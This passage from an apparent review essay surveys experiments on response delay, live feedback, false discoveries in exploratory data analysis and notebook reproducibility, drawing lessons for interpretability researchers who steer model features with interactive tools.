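The group with the five-minute lockout found better solutions than the group with free access, and used less of their own time and less computer time. The eight-minute group did worse than both. The people who restrained themselves did almost as well as those with free access, with half as many trials. The effect of lockout was significant at the 2.5 percent level, though experience mattered more. The less experienced members of the five-minute group did better than their experience would predict, while the more experienced members of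 the eight-minute group did worse.

The groups were too small to establish the ideal length of a pause, and Boehm called the experiment exploratory and planned a larger one. Still, unlimited quick trials went with worse results in this experiment. People generally disliked the restriction, even in the groups that performed well. *A Study of User Behavior in Problemsolving with an Interactive Computer* (Seven, Boehm and Watson, 1971) also reports that some participants felt pressured by the system to enter their next attempt too soon, and that participants remembered their own problem-solving inaccurately. Their inaccurate recall is a reason to record what researchers do with a tool instead of interviewing them afterwards.

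The lockout began only after people had seen their result, so they could study it during the pause, unlike someone waiting five minutes for a result. A steering page could similarly show the output as soon as it was ready and then freeze the slider, or ask the researcher to write down a prediction before moving the slider again.

### Delays in finding a hidden mechanism

Delays before the result had different effects on different tasks. Morfield, Wiesen and colleagues (1969), in *Initial Experiments on the Effects of System Delay on On-Line Problem-Solving*, varied the delay from about 1 second to 100 seconds. The only participants were the four authors, who knew which delay they were working under. They measured total time and also net time, which excludes the waiting:

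net time = total time − number of outputs × delay

In the first task, participants bent a line on a screen by adding bumps to it until it fit between two curves. Net time fell as the delay grew, because they used the wait to plan the next bump and often to type the command. They also seemed to need slightly fewer commands. The earlier model left out this possibility that a researcher does useful work while she waits.

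The second task was closer to interpretability. The computer displayed two input signals and the output that a hidden network had made from them. Participants had to infer which of eight transformations the network applied to each input, and whether it then multiplied or averaged the results, giving 8 × 8 × 2 = 128 possible networks. They typically guessed one transformation, worked backwards from the output, and looked at what remained. In this task, net time rose with the delay, so waiting also slowed the rest of the work. The number of outputs participants requested hardly changed. Sixteen more varied problems in numerical computing showed the same pattern.

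If this holds for steering, the model understates the benefit of short waits, because it assumes that thinking time per trial doesn't depend on the length of the wait. Morfield and colleagues interpret the extra time as a sign that long delays are distracting. But four people testing themselves can't establish how large the effect is, and even their shortest delays were too long to show the effect of the fractions of a second that matter when someone drags a slider.

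### Puzzles and the cost of a move

Psychologists later studied planning by making moves slower or more laborious. In *Planning and the user interface*, O'Hara and Payne (1999) start from the idea that people weigh the effort of thinking against the effort of acting, so they should plan more and try fewer moves when each move takes more time or effort. They tested this prediction in three experiments, including one in which only undoing a move took extra time or effort. Earlier work, including a study by Svendsen in 1991, had found that people learned more from computer puzzles when they had to type commands, wait for feedback or struggle to correct an error, and learned less with direct manipulation.

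In *The influence of goal-state access cost on planning during problem solving* (Waldron, Patrick and Duggan, 2011), 36 people rearranged blocks to match a target pattern. People planned more before acting when they had to move the mouse and wait 2.5 seconds to see the target. Steering a model often takes about that long, so a slow page with steering sliders may already encourage some planning by accident.

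People who plan further ahead do not necessarily finish sooner. In *Interfaces to Encourage Look-ahead*, Chambers (2006) tried to measure planning ahead because he considered the earlier evidence indirect. In his first experiment, people solving a sliding-tile puzzle had to enter three moves in advance. This did not improve their performance and may have harmed it. People rewarded with points for planning further ahead solved the puzzles more efficiently than a comparison group, but their total time stayed the same because they spent longer thinking between moves. Slowing the computer's responses in another puzzle also improved performance, but people seemed to adapt to the delay, and it had less effect than the reward.

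Making fewer moves in the same time helps a researcher who wants more true findings per hour only if each move uses a lot of resources or risks a false finding. Some experiments also found that easy moves save time. In the Tower of Hanoi, people move disks between pegs one at a time and may never place a larger disk on a smaller one. Noyes and Garland (2003), in *Solving the Tower of Hanoi*, found that people who worked on the puzzle in their heads used the fewest moves, but took longer and failed more often than people using a computer. *Thinking With a Mouse* reports an experiment with a harder puzzle that has the same underlying structure. People who could move its parts on a screen solved it in half the time taken by people using paper and pencil.

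These results are consistent with each other if the usefulness of a live display depends on how much the user would otherwise have to remember. A researcher who steers three features at once while trying to remember what each did alone has a memory burden like that of someone solving the Tower of Hanoi mentally. A saved table of outputs would also reduce that burden, so the benefit may not come from the slider.

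### Problems without a test for the right answer

Nearly all these tasks included a test of success. A debugged program had to process a standard set of inputs without errors, and the computer scored every plan for the hospitals. In the task with the hidden network, participants could type the command TEST to check whether their answer was right. Participants could therefore lose time on a bad idea, but they could not easily finish with a wrong answer and believe it was right.

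That makes such tasks unusually favorable to fast, careless trials. If checking a finding takes no time in the earlier model, the session with 30 seconds of thought per trial yields 4.7 true findings an hour, compared with 2.4 for the careful session with equally short waits. If each check takes ten minutes, the yields are 1.7 and 1.5. A researcher who decides that a feature stands for ships has no TEST command to check this, so she should expect to gain less from quick trials than a programmer with the same habits.

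The Air Force results suggest the opposite, since skilled users got more out of time-sharing on open-ended problems, which are common in interpretability research. Gold's participants also did much better with time-sharing on a problem whose solutions varied in quality. The old trials probably apply best to the parts of interpretability where a researcher can recognize success, such as looking for one prompt on which a model reveals a hidden instruction.

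## Experiments on speed and error in interactive data analysis

Exploring a dataset resembles interpretability research more closely than debugging does, because the analyst has no TEST command to check whether a pattern is real. She filters and zooms through charts and has to decide whether to believe what she notices. Some experimenters have varied how fast the charts respond and counted the observations people made about the data. Others have planted known relationships in artificial data and checked whether the patterns people reported were real.

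### Half a second of delay

Liu and Heer (2014), in *The Effects of Interactive Latency on Exploratory Visual Analysis*, added half a second to the response time of a fast charting tool. Sixteen people with some experience of data analysis spent up to 30 minutes exploring each of two public datasets. One held 4.5 million check-ins from a location-sharing app, and the other held 140 million records of US flights. The tool showed each dataset in several linked charts. Users could point at a bar in one chart to highlight the matching records in the others, a technique called brushing.

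Each participant explored one dataset with the delay and the other without it. Liu and Heer balanced the order and did not tell participants about the delay. Without the delay, brushing took 20 milliseconds, panning took 100 and zooming took 1,000. Liu and Heer had first tried adding a one-second delay, but pilot users found the tool unusable, especially for brushing.

Participants said aloud whatever they found interesting. Liu and Heer transcribed the recordings, split them into single statements and sorted the statements into seven categories. An observation was something a person could read from one state of the display, such as a bump in check-ins after lunch. A generalization drew on several states, for example that most airlines' flight numbers hold steady from month to month. A hypothesis was a conjecture, such as a link between check-ins and internet use. The other categories were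 questions, recalled knowledge, comments on the interface and descriptions of imagined charts. One researcher did most of the sorting and consulted the other.

With the delay, participants brushed less and loaded fewer distinct portions of the data. They also made fewer observations, generalizations and hypotheses per minute, and switched less often between observing and other kinds of thinking. Liu and Heer doubt that participants had lost interest, because they didn't end their sessions sooner or ask significantly fewer questions. The drop in observations and generalizations came from those that combined charts, which people make by brushing. The rates of those based on a single chart didn't change significantly.

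Liu and Heer tested 28 measures. Twelve passed the 5 percent threshold, compared with the one or two expected by chance if the delay had no effect (28 × 0.05 = 1.4). Six of the twelve are weaker evidence because the slowed software dropped some actions that users took in quick succession. This lowers the counts of completed actions and data loaded, regardless of what the user was thinking.

People who had the delay in their first session also made fewer observations and generalizations in the second, when the tool ran at full speed. This carry-over is less certain than the main result because the test for it compares the eight people who started with the delay to the eight who started without it. The same pattern would appear if the first group happened to be less talkative. Liu and Heer cite independent support from Brutlag's work on Google search, where a 300-millisecond delay led people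 to search less, even for days after the delay ended.

Six of the sixteen participants reported no difference in responsiveness between the sessions, and fifteen thought the delay had not influenced them. A researcher's impression that her tool is fast enough is therefore weak evidence that it is.

Zooming already took a full second, and the same half-second delay had little effect on how often people did it. Steering a model takes at least that long, so making it half a second faster may not help much. Pointing at words to see which features they activate is more like brushing. If Liu and Heer's result carries over to interpretability, a page for browsing stored activations would gain more from faster responses than a steering page would.

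### Waits of six and twelve seconds

Steering delays are closer to those in *How Progressive Visualizations Affect Exploratory Analysis* (Zgraggen, Galakatos and colleagues, 2017), which compared three ways of showing a chart. A blocking display showed nothing until the computer had processed all the data, which took 6 seconds for half the participants and 12 for the others. An instantaneous display showed the finished chart in about 0.13 seconds. A progressive display almost immediately showed an estimate from the first tenth of the data, with error bars or margins of error, and refined it in steps over the same 6 or 12 seconds.

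Twenty-four students thought aloud while using each of the three displays for up to 12 minutes, with a different dataset for each display. Zgraggen and colleagues counted insights such as "France produces more wines than the US".

| Display | Insights per minute | Share of possible charts viewed per minute | Brushing actions per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instantaneous | 1.48 | 1.6% | 4.6 |
| Progressive | 1.36 | 1.3% | 2.1 |
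| Blocking | 1.07 | 0.8% | 1.2 |

Participants reported 38 percent more insights per minute with the instantaneous display than with the blocking one, and 27 percent more with the progressive display. The instantaneous and progressive displays differed significantly only in brushing. Insights were about equally original in all three conditions, judging by how many other participants reported the same thing.

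Waiting alone could explain why insights came more slowly with the blocking display. An insight took about 56 seconds with that display and 41 with the instantaneous one, and the 15-second gap equals a little more than one 12-second wait or two and a half 6-second waits. If waiting were the whole explanation, the 12-second wait should have slowed people more than the 6-second wait. Zgraggen and colleagues found no significant difference between the two, but with twelve people in each group they could easily have missed one.

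Two participants saw some benefit in the blocking display. One felt more confident in its results because they were based on a lot of data. The other used the wait to think, but suspected that this might keep people from finding surprising facts, since they would look only for what they had thought of while waiting.

The progressive display is useful to interpretability researchers because it makes a batch run partly interactive. A script that steers a feature on 500 prompts could plot the first 50 results within a minute and keep updating the plot. The researcher could then abandon a bad idea early and still get the full result for a good one. Zgraggen and colleagues' participants did move on early, letting only 46 percent of progressive charts finish, compared with 56 percent of blocking ones. But a researcher who stops a run as soon as the partial result looks convincing will accept more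 chance effects than one who always waits for the end. Zgraggen and colleagues left open how much a chart would have to change before people withdrew what they had said about it.

### Delay in easy and hard searches

Battle, Crouser and colleagues argue in *The Role of Latency and Task Complexity in Predicting Visual Search Behavior* that the effect of delay depends on the difficulty of the task. They asked people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs, to find a dinosaur in a grid of 400 pictures, nearly all of birds. Participants saw about 1 percent of the grid at a time and dragged it to see more. They weren't told that the grid contained two dinosaurs. Pictures on the way to one loaded at once, while those on the way to the other took up to 14 seconds, depending on the participant. If people avoid delay, they should tend to find the dinosaur in the faster-loading direction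 first.

Battle and colleagues made the task easier by giving hints. Delay did not significantly affect which dinosaur people found first when they had no hint or knew only which half of the grid to search, but it did when they knew two exact places to look. With that hint, 19 of 20 people found the dinosaur on the fast side first when the slow side took 14 seconds, compared with 10 of 21 when neither side had a delay. In a repeat with delays spread evenly between zero and 14 seconds, the relationship was weaker and not significant at the 5 percent level.

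Delay could still be harmful in hard tasks. Battle and colleagues measured where people went, not how long they took. Without a hint, the share who found the fast dinosaur first rose from 58 percent with no delay to 76 percent with the longest delay, but with only about 20 people in each group, that could be chance. In pilot tests, they saw no effect from a half-second delay. That fits Liu and Heer's findings, because panning was the only action available, and a half-second delay hadn't significantly changed how often Liu and Heer's participants tried to pan.

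Suppose a researcher has narrowed her search to two features that look equally promising, one that loads instantly and one that takes ten seconds. Battle and colleagues' results on the easy task suggest that she will often start with the fast one, even though loading time is unrelated to the model she is studying.

### How many insights were true

Neither Liu and Heer nor Zgraggen and colleagues (2017) checked whether people's remarks were true. Liu and Heer didn't require participants to verify anything, and the 2017 study gave every insight equal weight. For *Investigating the Effect of the Multiple Comparisons Problem in Visual Analysis* (2018), Zgraggen, Zhao and colleagues generated the data themselves, so they knew which relationships were real. They found that over 60 percent of insights were false. Zgraggen's doctoral thesis, *Towards Accessible Data Analysis* (2018), describes the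 experiment in full.

One kind of dataset described customers of an invented shop, using 12 attributes such as age and average purchase. The other described people in an invented sleep study, using 10 attributes. A program paired the attributes at random and made the two in each pair correlated. Attributes from different pairs were unrelated. The shop data therefore had 6 real relationships among 66 possible ones (12 × 11 / 2), and the sleep data had 5 among 45. About one possible relationship in ten was real, which happens to be the share of true hypotheses assumed in the earlier model of trials and findings.

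Twenty-eight students with some training in statistics each received a different dataset of 300 or 1,000 records. They had up to 15 minutes to explore it with a drag-and-drop charting tool and write down any reliable observations about the wider population of customers or patients. Zgraggen dropped six observations that made no claim about that population or rested on a misread chart, which left 155.

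For about 70 percent of the insights, the program's settings showed directly whether the claim was true. For the rest, such as a claim about the average age in one region, Zgraggen generated 100 million records with the same settings and tested the claim on those. An insight could assert a pattern or deny one, and it could be right or wrong either way. Multiplying the average scores by the number of participants gives these totals:

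| | Pattern was real | Pattern was not real |
|---|---|---|
| Participant reported a pattern | 28 | 91 |
| Participant reported no pattern | 1 | 35 |

Of the 155 insights, 92 (59 percent) were wrong. The published figure is slightly higher because it averages the participants' individual error rates. The false discovery rate, which counts only reports of a pattern, was higher, at 76 percent of the pooled reports, or 74 percent averaged over participants. Participants were nearly always right when they reported no pattern, but that took little skill, since someone who denied every possible relationship would have been right about nine times in ten.

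Participants who rated their statistical knowledge higher were not significantly more accurate, and neither were those who had 1,000 records instead of 300. But only 14 people in Zgraggen's study had each size of dataset, so a moderate benefit from more data is still possible.

Zgraggen then translated each insight the participants had reported into a statistical hypothesis and tested it by repeatedly shuffling or resampling the data to see how often chance alone produced a pattern as strong. When he ran these tests on the data that the participant had explored, the false discovery rate fell from 74 percent to 11 percent. He also tried two stricter methods. The rate was 4.6 percent when he repeated the tests on a new dataset that the program had generated with the same settings. It was 6.2 percent when he kept the original data but corrected for every comparison the participant had made,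 including those she had looked at and not reported.

Of the participants' 155 insights, Zgraggen found only one that was correct but that no test confirmed.

### Twenty-eight looks in fifteen minutes

To count the comparisons that participants made but didn't report, Zgraggen tracked their eye movements, then replayed the whole session with each of them and asked what they had been looking for. He found 620 such comparisons, or about 22 per person. Including the insights they reported, participants averaged roughly 28 comparisons each in 15 minutes.

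The earlier calculation for ten and forty comparisons applies to these looks too. If there is nothing to find and each of *n* independent looks has a 5 percent chance of producing a false positive, the chance of at least one is

1 − (1 − 0.05)ⁿ

This risk is 23 percent for five looks, just over half for fourteen, and 76 percent for the 28 looks an average participant took. An hour at the same pace would raise it above 99 percent. The formula overstates the risk when looks overlap, because if one chart is misleading, another chart of mostly the same records tends to be misleading too.

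However, the number of looks explains less than half of the false insights. Even if none of the patterns had been real, 28 looks at a 5 percent error rate would produce 1.4 false positives on average, and participants reported 3.25. They accepted a false pattern on about 12 percent of their looks, so their standard was looser than 5 percent. The test results also suggest that this looser standard mattered more than the number of looks. Applying an ordinary test to each reported insight, and correcting only for the other reported insights, removed most of the errors. Allowing for unreported looks or using new data made a real but much smaller improvement, lowering the false discovery rate from 11 percent to about 5.

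A researcher can make the standard stricter as the number of looks grows. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, so each of 28 looks would need a p-value of at most 0.05/28, or about 0.0018. This keeps the chance of any false positive to at most 5 percent but misses more real effects. Researchers can instead limit the false discovery rate, which tolerates some errors among many findings. *Nobody Puts Bonferroni in a Corner* (2026) recommends the stricter kind of control when most of the ideas tested are false and each error does specific harm. By that reasoning, a team labeling 10,000 features could limit the false discovery rate, but a team that wants to build a safety monitor on one feature it believes to represent deception should use the stricter control.

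### Judging charts for money

Zgraggen's participants were not rewarded for being careful. Sarma, Pu and colleagues (2024), in *Odds and Insights*, object that without stated rewards and penalties, we cannot judge whether a 60 percent error rate is bad. The students may have assumed that a true insight was very valuable and a false one carried no penalty, in which case it was sensible to report everything. They also had to guess how uncertain each average was, because the charts did not show it.

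Sarma and colleagues addressed both problems in an online experiment with 180 people. Each participant played a manager who saw the profits of 20 stores in each of 12, 16 or 20 regions. They had to decide which regions had an average profit above zero across all 200 of the region's stores. About 70 percent of the regions were actually unprofitable. One group saw a dot for each store, another saw the average with a 50 percent confidence interval, and the third saw a curve showing how likely each value of the average was.

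Correctly marking a region as profitable earned 50 points, and doing so wrongly cost 150. Leaving a region unmarked earned 10 points if it was unprofitable and cost 40 if it was profitable. If *q* is the probability that a region is profitable, marking it gains more points on average when

50*q* − 150(1 − *q*) > 10(1 − *q*) − 40*q*

which works out as *q* > 0.64. A manager who wanted the most points should therefore have marked a region only if it was at least 64 percent likely to be profitable.

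The average false discovery rate was 39 percent with intervals and 34 percent with curves. Sarma and colleagues had designed the rewards to encourage a rate of 25 percent or less. They also calculated the rates for two statistical methods. A simple test that ignored the number of regions had a rate of about 45 percent, and the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, a standard correction, stayed below 20 percent. People who saw intervals or curves did better than the uncorrected test but worse than the corrected one, and people who saw only dots did worse than both.

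Participants hardly adapted to the number of comparisons. Their chance of a false positive stayed about the same whether they judged 12 regions or 20, and only two of the 180 described a strategy that considered the whole set of charts from the start. More became cautious after losing points, and nine did some guessing. People with intervals or curves also missed more of the profitable regions, so part of their advantage came from marking fewer regions.

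The tasks were too different for the fall from 74 percent to 34 percent to measure the value of incentives. Sarma and colleagues chose the question and put all the charts on one page, while Zgraggen's students chose what to look at next and what to claim. Every participant in the 2024 experiment also had the same incentives, so the only controlled comparison is between displays. That comparison applies to steering pages. If a page shows one output at each slider setting, the user has even less information than the people who saw dots. A page that ran 20 prompts at each setting and drew an interval around the rate of maritime words would give her much of the help that Sarma and colleagues' participants had.

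A third set of results, from Battle and Heer's *Characterizing Exploratory Visual Analysis* (2019), is more encouraging. In that study, 27 users of Tableau, a commercial charting program, answered questions about three datasets. About 20 percent of their answers were wrong, according to Sarma and colleagues. For one question, users had to say which of four aircraft parts seemed to suffer damage most often. Battle and Heer suggested that their participants did better than Zgraggen's because they knew more about data and had more focused tasks. A question with four possible answers also removes most of the ways to go wrong, since the user doesn't have to decide whether there is anything to find. If focus is the main reason, an interpretability researcher should trust her tool more when she asks which of four features responds most to a prompt than when she asks what a feature means.

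### True insights per hour

None of these experiments both varied the tool's delay and checked whether the findings were true, so they don't show whether a faster tool yields more true insights or just more remarks.

Combining the two studies' numbers gives a rough estimate of how many true insights each display yields. If 40 percent of insights are true at any speed, which is close to the share in Zgraggen's experiment, then at the rates from the 2017 study an hour with the instantaneous display would yield 89 insights, 36 true and 53 false. An hour with the blocking display would yield 64, 26 true and 38 false. The instantaneous display would produce more true insights per hour unless its share of true insights fell from 40 to 29 percent.

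The fast display's advantage depends on how long it takes to check an insight. If each check takes ten minutes, the researcher spends 641 seconds on each insight with the fast display and 656 with the slow one, and the advantage shrinks from 38 percent to about 2 percent. A fall in the share of true insights from 40 to 39 percent would then cancel it. If an automatic test takes five seconds of her time, the advantage is still 34 percent. So a team that checks its findings slowly would gain more from faster checks than from faster-responding charts.

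| Time to check one insight | Time per insight, instantaneous | Time per insight, blocking | Advantage of the faster display |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41 s | 56 s | 38% |
| 5 seconds | 46 s | 61 s | 34% |
| 1 minute | 101 s | 116 s | 15% |
| 10 minutes | 641 s | 656 s | 2% |

The 40 percent figure may be too low for remarks made while thinking aloud. "France produces more wines than the US" may describe only the records on the screen, and someone who reads the chart correctly can't be wrong about those. Zgraggen's students had to make claims about people outside the data. They were also more selective, writing down one insight every two or three minutes, whereas the students in 2017 voiced at least one a minute. Many of the extra remarks people make with a fast tool may be ones they would never have written down.

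### When a test follows

Defenders of exploration reply, as Tukey did, that a high error rate is acceptable because exploration only has to produce hypotheses for a later study to test. *On the nineteenth-century origins of significance testing and p-hacking* (2026) explains that Tukey named exploratory data analysis partly because scientists often can't know in advance what they will think of doing, so formal corrections for multiple comparisons don't fit their work. Pu and Kay quote Tukey as calling it "destructively foolish" to treat exploratory findings as confirmed.

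Zgraggen's results support this reply, but only if people actually run the test. Before testing, three in four reported patterns were false. After testing, about one in twenty were, and almost no true findings were lost. But only about a quarter of the participants mentioned wanting to verify an insight statistically. Professional researchers may do better, although they have their own reasons to skip the test. *On the nineteenth-century origins of significance testing and p-hacking* observes that purely exploratory work has not led to publication and prestige, which tempts researchers to present exploratory findings as established.

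The way developers evaluate their tools can add to the problem. *Divisi* (2025) presents a tool for finding unusual subgroups in data and, like Tukey, separates exploration from hypothesis testing. In its evaluation, 13 data scientists thought aloud while using the tool. In the evaluation of *VisCanvas* (2026), a tool for making charts with a language model's help, 20 people explored data for up to 20 minutes per interface and aimed to record at least four insights each time. The research questions covered ease, preference, helpful features and strategies, but not whether the insights were true. A quota of insights with no penalty for errors also gives participants a motive to report as much as possible, the same motive that Sarma and colleagues suspected in the earlier study.

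Even when a claim is tested later, an error can waste the exploration done before the test. One of Zgraggen's students wrongly concluded that people who fall asleep faster sleep better. She spent the rest of her session looking for things that affect how long people take to fall asleep, such as stress and fitness, which she might otherwise have ignored. If her tool had tested the first claim immediately, she could have spent that time on something else. Zgraggen proposed software that would do this by inferring the hypothesis from what the user looks at and says. In a first attempt, a simple program used transcripts of participants' remarks to sort their claims into five types, and was right 68 percent of the time. A steering page wouldn't have to guess if it asked the researcher to type her claim. It could then test the claim on a few hundred new prompts while she continues to explore.

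## Evidence from scientific computing, notebooks and live programming

The experiments described so far mostly gave people invented tasks. Scientists and programmers have used interactive tools for decades in their own work, where mistakes have consequences, so their experience is more relevant to research than a sliding-tile puzzle. But they usually chose their tools because they liked them, and few measured how they would have done without them.

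### Steering a simulation while it runs

Computational steering means changing a simulation while it is running. The usual alternative is to run it as a batch job on a large computer. Molecular dynamics, the simulation of how atoms move, is a good example. The computer works out the force on every atom, moves each atom a tiny distance and repeats. In the interactive version, the user can grab an atom, and the program adds another force:

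total force = force from the molecules themselves + force from the user

Many papers about such systems only describe the software. *Sampling molecular conformations and dynamics in a multi-user virtual reality framework* (O'Connor, Deeks and colleagues, 2018) also reports how long people took to do the same tasks in virtual reality (VR), with a mouse and screen, and on a touchscreen tablet. In VR, they wore a headset and gripped simulated atoms with a controller in each hand, as if with tweezers. All three versions used the same simulation software and ran at 30 frames per second.

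Thirty-two staff and students at the University of Bristol threaded a methane molecule through a carbon nanotube and reversed the twist of a spiral molecule called helicene. Another 32 people, at a conference on biomolecular simulation, tied a knot in a small protein chain. Everyone used all three devices, in an order that varied between participants.

| Task | Time limit | Result in VR |
|---|---|---|
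| Thread methane through a nanotube | 180 s | about twice as fast as with the other devices |
| Reverse the twist of helicene | 210 s | similar completion rate, but median time 30–40% shorter than on the touchscreen |
| Tie a knot in a protein chain | 180 s | much faster; the task was very difficult with the other devices |

A later paper from the same laboratory, *OMG-VR* (2019), puts the speed-up for the knot at about ten times. That ratio is probably imprecise. If few people managed the knot with a mouse in three minutes, it depends heavily on those few.

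All three versions in this experiment were live, so participants saw results immediately and chose each step freely whichever device they used. The experiment therefore isolates the effect of the display and of how people moved the atoms, and doesn't compare interactive work with batch work. The display and controls made a large difference when the task required complicated movements in three dimensions. They mattered less for helicene, which people could reverse with a simple circular motion on a flat screen. A steering slider moves along only one dimension, so a more elaborate way of moving it would probably help even less.

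The participants also knew what they were trying to do and had watched a video of the knot, whereas a researcher studying a feature doesn't know what she will find. *Interactive molecular dynamics in virtual reality for accurate flexible protein-ligand docking* (Deeks, Walters and colleagues, 2020) came a little closer to discovery. Experienced users guided drug molecules into the pockets of three proteins and recreated the positions known from crystal structures within 5 to 10 minutes. The known structures made it possible to check the results, but recreating a known position doesn't show that users would recognize the right one if nobody had found it yet.

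The best evidence that people can beat an automated search comes from Foldit, an online game in which players fold proteins. O'Connor and colleagues cite cases in which players made better predictions than algorithms because they were willing to pass through unpromising arrangements that the algorithms avoided. These cases were selected, so we can't infer from them how often players won. Other researchers then studied the players' strategies and used them to build new algorithms. An advantage of live work may therefore be temporary, since a strategy that people discover by hand can later be scripted.

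A user steering a molecule may drag it along a path that it would almost never take by itself, much as strong steering can make a language model produce text that it would not normally write. O'Connor, Bennie and colleagues (2019) explain in *Interactive molecular dynamics in virtual reality from quantum chemistry to drug binding*, a later paper on the same software, that the user's force pushes the simulation out of equilibrium, the balanced state it would otherwise settle into. Their software limits the force and can reset the speeds of the atoms when the user lets go, but the molecule may still follow an unlikely path. The 2018 paper suggests using paths found in VR as starting points for automated searches, so that a person proposes a path and a batch run explores around it.

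### Re-running published notebooks

Notebooks are probably the most common interactive tool in computational science. Because they keep code, explanations and results in one file, they should be a good record of what the researcher did. Two large audits tested this by rerunning other people's notebooks.

Pimentel, Murta and colleagues (2019), in *A Large-scale Study about Quality and Reproducibility of Jupyter Notebooks*, tried to re-run 863,878 of the Jupyter notebooks they had collected from GitHub. Samuel and Mietchen (2023), in *Computational reproducibility of Jupyter notebooks from biomedical publications*, did the same for notebooks that accompany biomedical papers. Samuel and Mietchen (2022) reported a smaller version of that audit, run in 2021, under the same title.

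| | GitHub notebooks | Biomedical notebooks, 2021 | Biomedical notebooks, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempted | 863,878 | 4,169 | 15,817 |
| Ran without errors | 208,323 (24.1%) | 396 (9.5%) | 1,203 (7.6%) |
| Gave the same results | 34,836 (4.0%) | 245 (5.9%) | 879 (5.6%) |

These percentages include notebooks that the auditors couldn't start because their software packages would not install. In the 2023 audit, this happened to about a third of the notebooks. Among the 10,388 whose packages installed, 11.6 percent ran without errors and 8.5 percent reproduced their original results.

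Such low rates are worrying, but interactive work may not be the cause. Pimentel and colleagues point out that an earlier study by Collberg and others ran 24.9 percent of the code from general computer systems research, almost the same as their own 24.1 percent for notebooks. The two samples differ in many ways, so the comparison is weak, but it gives no sign that notebooks are harder to re-run than other research code.

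Whether a notebook runs does not show whether its findings are correct, since it may repeat the same mistake every time. The audits measure whether somebody else can check the work with little effort. In the earlier model, the time needed to check a finding can matter more than the time needed to produce it. A checker who has to spend an afternoon repairing a notebook will lose more time than a fast tool saves.

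### Hidden state and out-of-order cells

One cause of failure does come from interactive use. The user can run a notebook's blocks of code, called cells, in any order and any number of times. The computer keeps the values each cell sets, even if the user later changes or deletes the cell. Programmers call these values hidden state when they no longer match the code on the page.

Suppose a notebook has three cells. The first sets the steering strength to 0, the second adds 5 to it, and the third steers the model and prints the output. If the researcher accidentally runs the second cell twice, the strength is 10, but anyone reading the notebook will think it is 5. If she changes the 5 to an 8 and forgets to run the cell again, the third cell still uses the old strength. If she deletes the second cell, the strength stays in memory, but the notebook no longer shows where it came from.

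Running cells out of order causes a similar problem. The third cell might use a list of prompts that she defined further down the page. It works for her because she ran the lower cell first, but a colleague who starts at the top gets an error message. That is better than the notebook running with the wrong strength, which nobody may notice.

Pimentel and colleagues found cells out of order in 36 percent of the notebooks whose running order they could reconstruct. About 15 percent of the notebooks they tried to run failed because the code used an undefined name, the typical error when cells are missing or out of order, and 29 percent failed because a package was missing. In Samuel and Mietchen's 2023 audit, 2.5 percent failed on an undefined name and 42 percent on a missing package.

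The figures for undefined names are hard to interpret. Pimentel and colleagues re-ran cells in the order the original user had run them and skipped any that the user had not run, which may itself have caused some errors. On the other hand, notebooks usually load their packages at the top, and a missing package stops the run there, so both audits probably missed some errors further down.

Hidden state could also explain why some notebooks ran without errors but gave different results. Samuel and Mietchen doubt that it was the main reason in their sample. Of the 324 notebooks with different results, only one came with a list of the packages it needed, whereas hundreds of the 879 with identical results did. This suggests that different software versions were usually the cause, and a script without such a list would have the same problem.

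Pimentel and colleagues' data also show how much interactive work a finished notebook leaves out. Jupyter numbers each run of a cell, and in half of the notebooks that had been run, the highest number was 30 or more, while the median notebook had 13 code cells. Among notebooks with a clear running order, 77 percent had gaps in the numbering because the user had rerun a cell or run code that was no longer in the notebook. A reader who wants to correct for multiple comparisons can therefore roughly estimate how many times the researcher ran something, but can't tell what she tried.

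The simplest remedy, which Pimentel and colleagues recommend, is to restart the notebook and run it from top to bottom before sharing it. Reactive notebooks are designed to prevent the problem automatically by tracking which cells depend on which others. When the user changes a cell, the notebook re-runs every cell that the change affects. In the steering example, changing the 5 to an 8 would immediately produce output at the new strength.

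One such notebook is marimo. In *Point, Revise, Review*, Gyarmati and colleagues (2026) use marimo's record of dependencies to trace a marked chart back to the code that produced it, so that an AI agent can work on that code. They demonstrate the system on one analysis and say that its effects on accuracy and efficiency have yet to be established.

Reactive notebooks don't solve the more common problem of missing packages. They also don't preserve abandoned trials, since new output replaces the old. Automatic re-running is convenient only when the affected cells run quickly. A small change near the top of an interpretability notebook could set off a sweep of 4,000 outputs that the researcher didn't want yet.

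### Live programming

Live programming tools apply the same idea to other kinds of software by updating a program's output as the programmer edits the code. Rein, Ramson and colleagues (2024) note in *Does Task Complexity Moderate the Benefits of Liveness?* that programmers consistently like this, but few experiments have tested whether it helps. They review three earlier experiments and add their own.

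| Participants | What the experiment varied | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 57 beginning students | no feedback, feedback at the press of a button, or automatic feedback | no significant difference |
| 29 students with considerable experience | automatic feedback, or feedback on request after 90 seconds | no overall difference in debugging accuracy |
| 10 experienced programmers | automatic feedback or none | faster repairs, but the same total time |
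| 37 programmers used to live tools | live tools for inspecting a running program | significantly less time spent debugging |

The experiment with 57 beginners could have missed a large effect. If they were divided equally, there were 19 in each condition. If their results also varied as much as the debugging times of Sackman's experienced programmers, the averages of two conditions would have had to differ by about 75 percent for the experiment to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference (0.82 × √(16/19) ≈ 0.75).

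With that caution, the beginners did no better with automatic feedback than with a button, as *Study of the Use of Property Probes in an Educational Setting* (2025) also notes. CodeProber, the tool in that paper, is a compromise between the two, showing nothing until the user asks about a particular part of the program and then keeping the answer up to date. If automatic updating adds little to a button that responds within seconds, a steering page could save compute by generating new text only when the user presses a "run" button, rather than every time the slider moves.

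The 29 experienced students looked for errors in two spreadsheet programs. Those with automatic feedback did better on the mathematical one but worse on the one that controlled a digital display. They also made more changes and felt more confident that they understood the problems, although they were no more accurate overall. If the study had used only one program, it would have found either a clear benefit or a clear harm, depending on the program.

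The ten programmers introduced as many errors with live feedback as without it. Those with live feedback fixed errors as they went, while the others wrote most of the program first and then made it work. Live feedback didn't reduce the total time. This is a reason for studies of interpretability tools to time the whole project, since a researcher might get her first result much sooner with a slider and still finish on the same day.

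Rein and colleagues' own experiment is the most favorable to live tools and the closest to interpretability. Participants used tools that show the values inside a program while it runs, much as a researcher looks at the activations inside a model. Overall, the tools reduced debugging time by a statistically significant amount. The experiment was designed mainly to test whether they help more on complex tasks than on simple ones. The measured benefit was larger on complex tasks, but the difference was not statistically significant, perhaps because there were too few participants.

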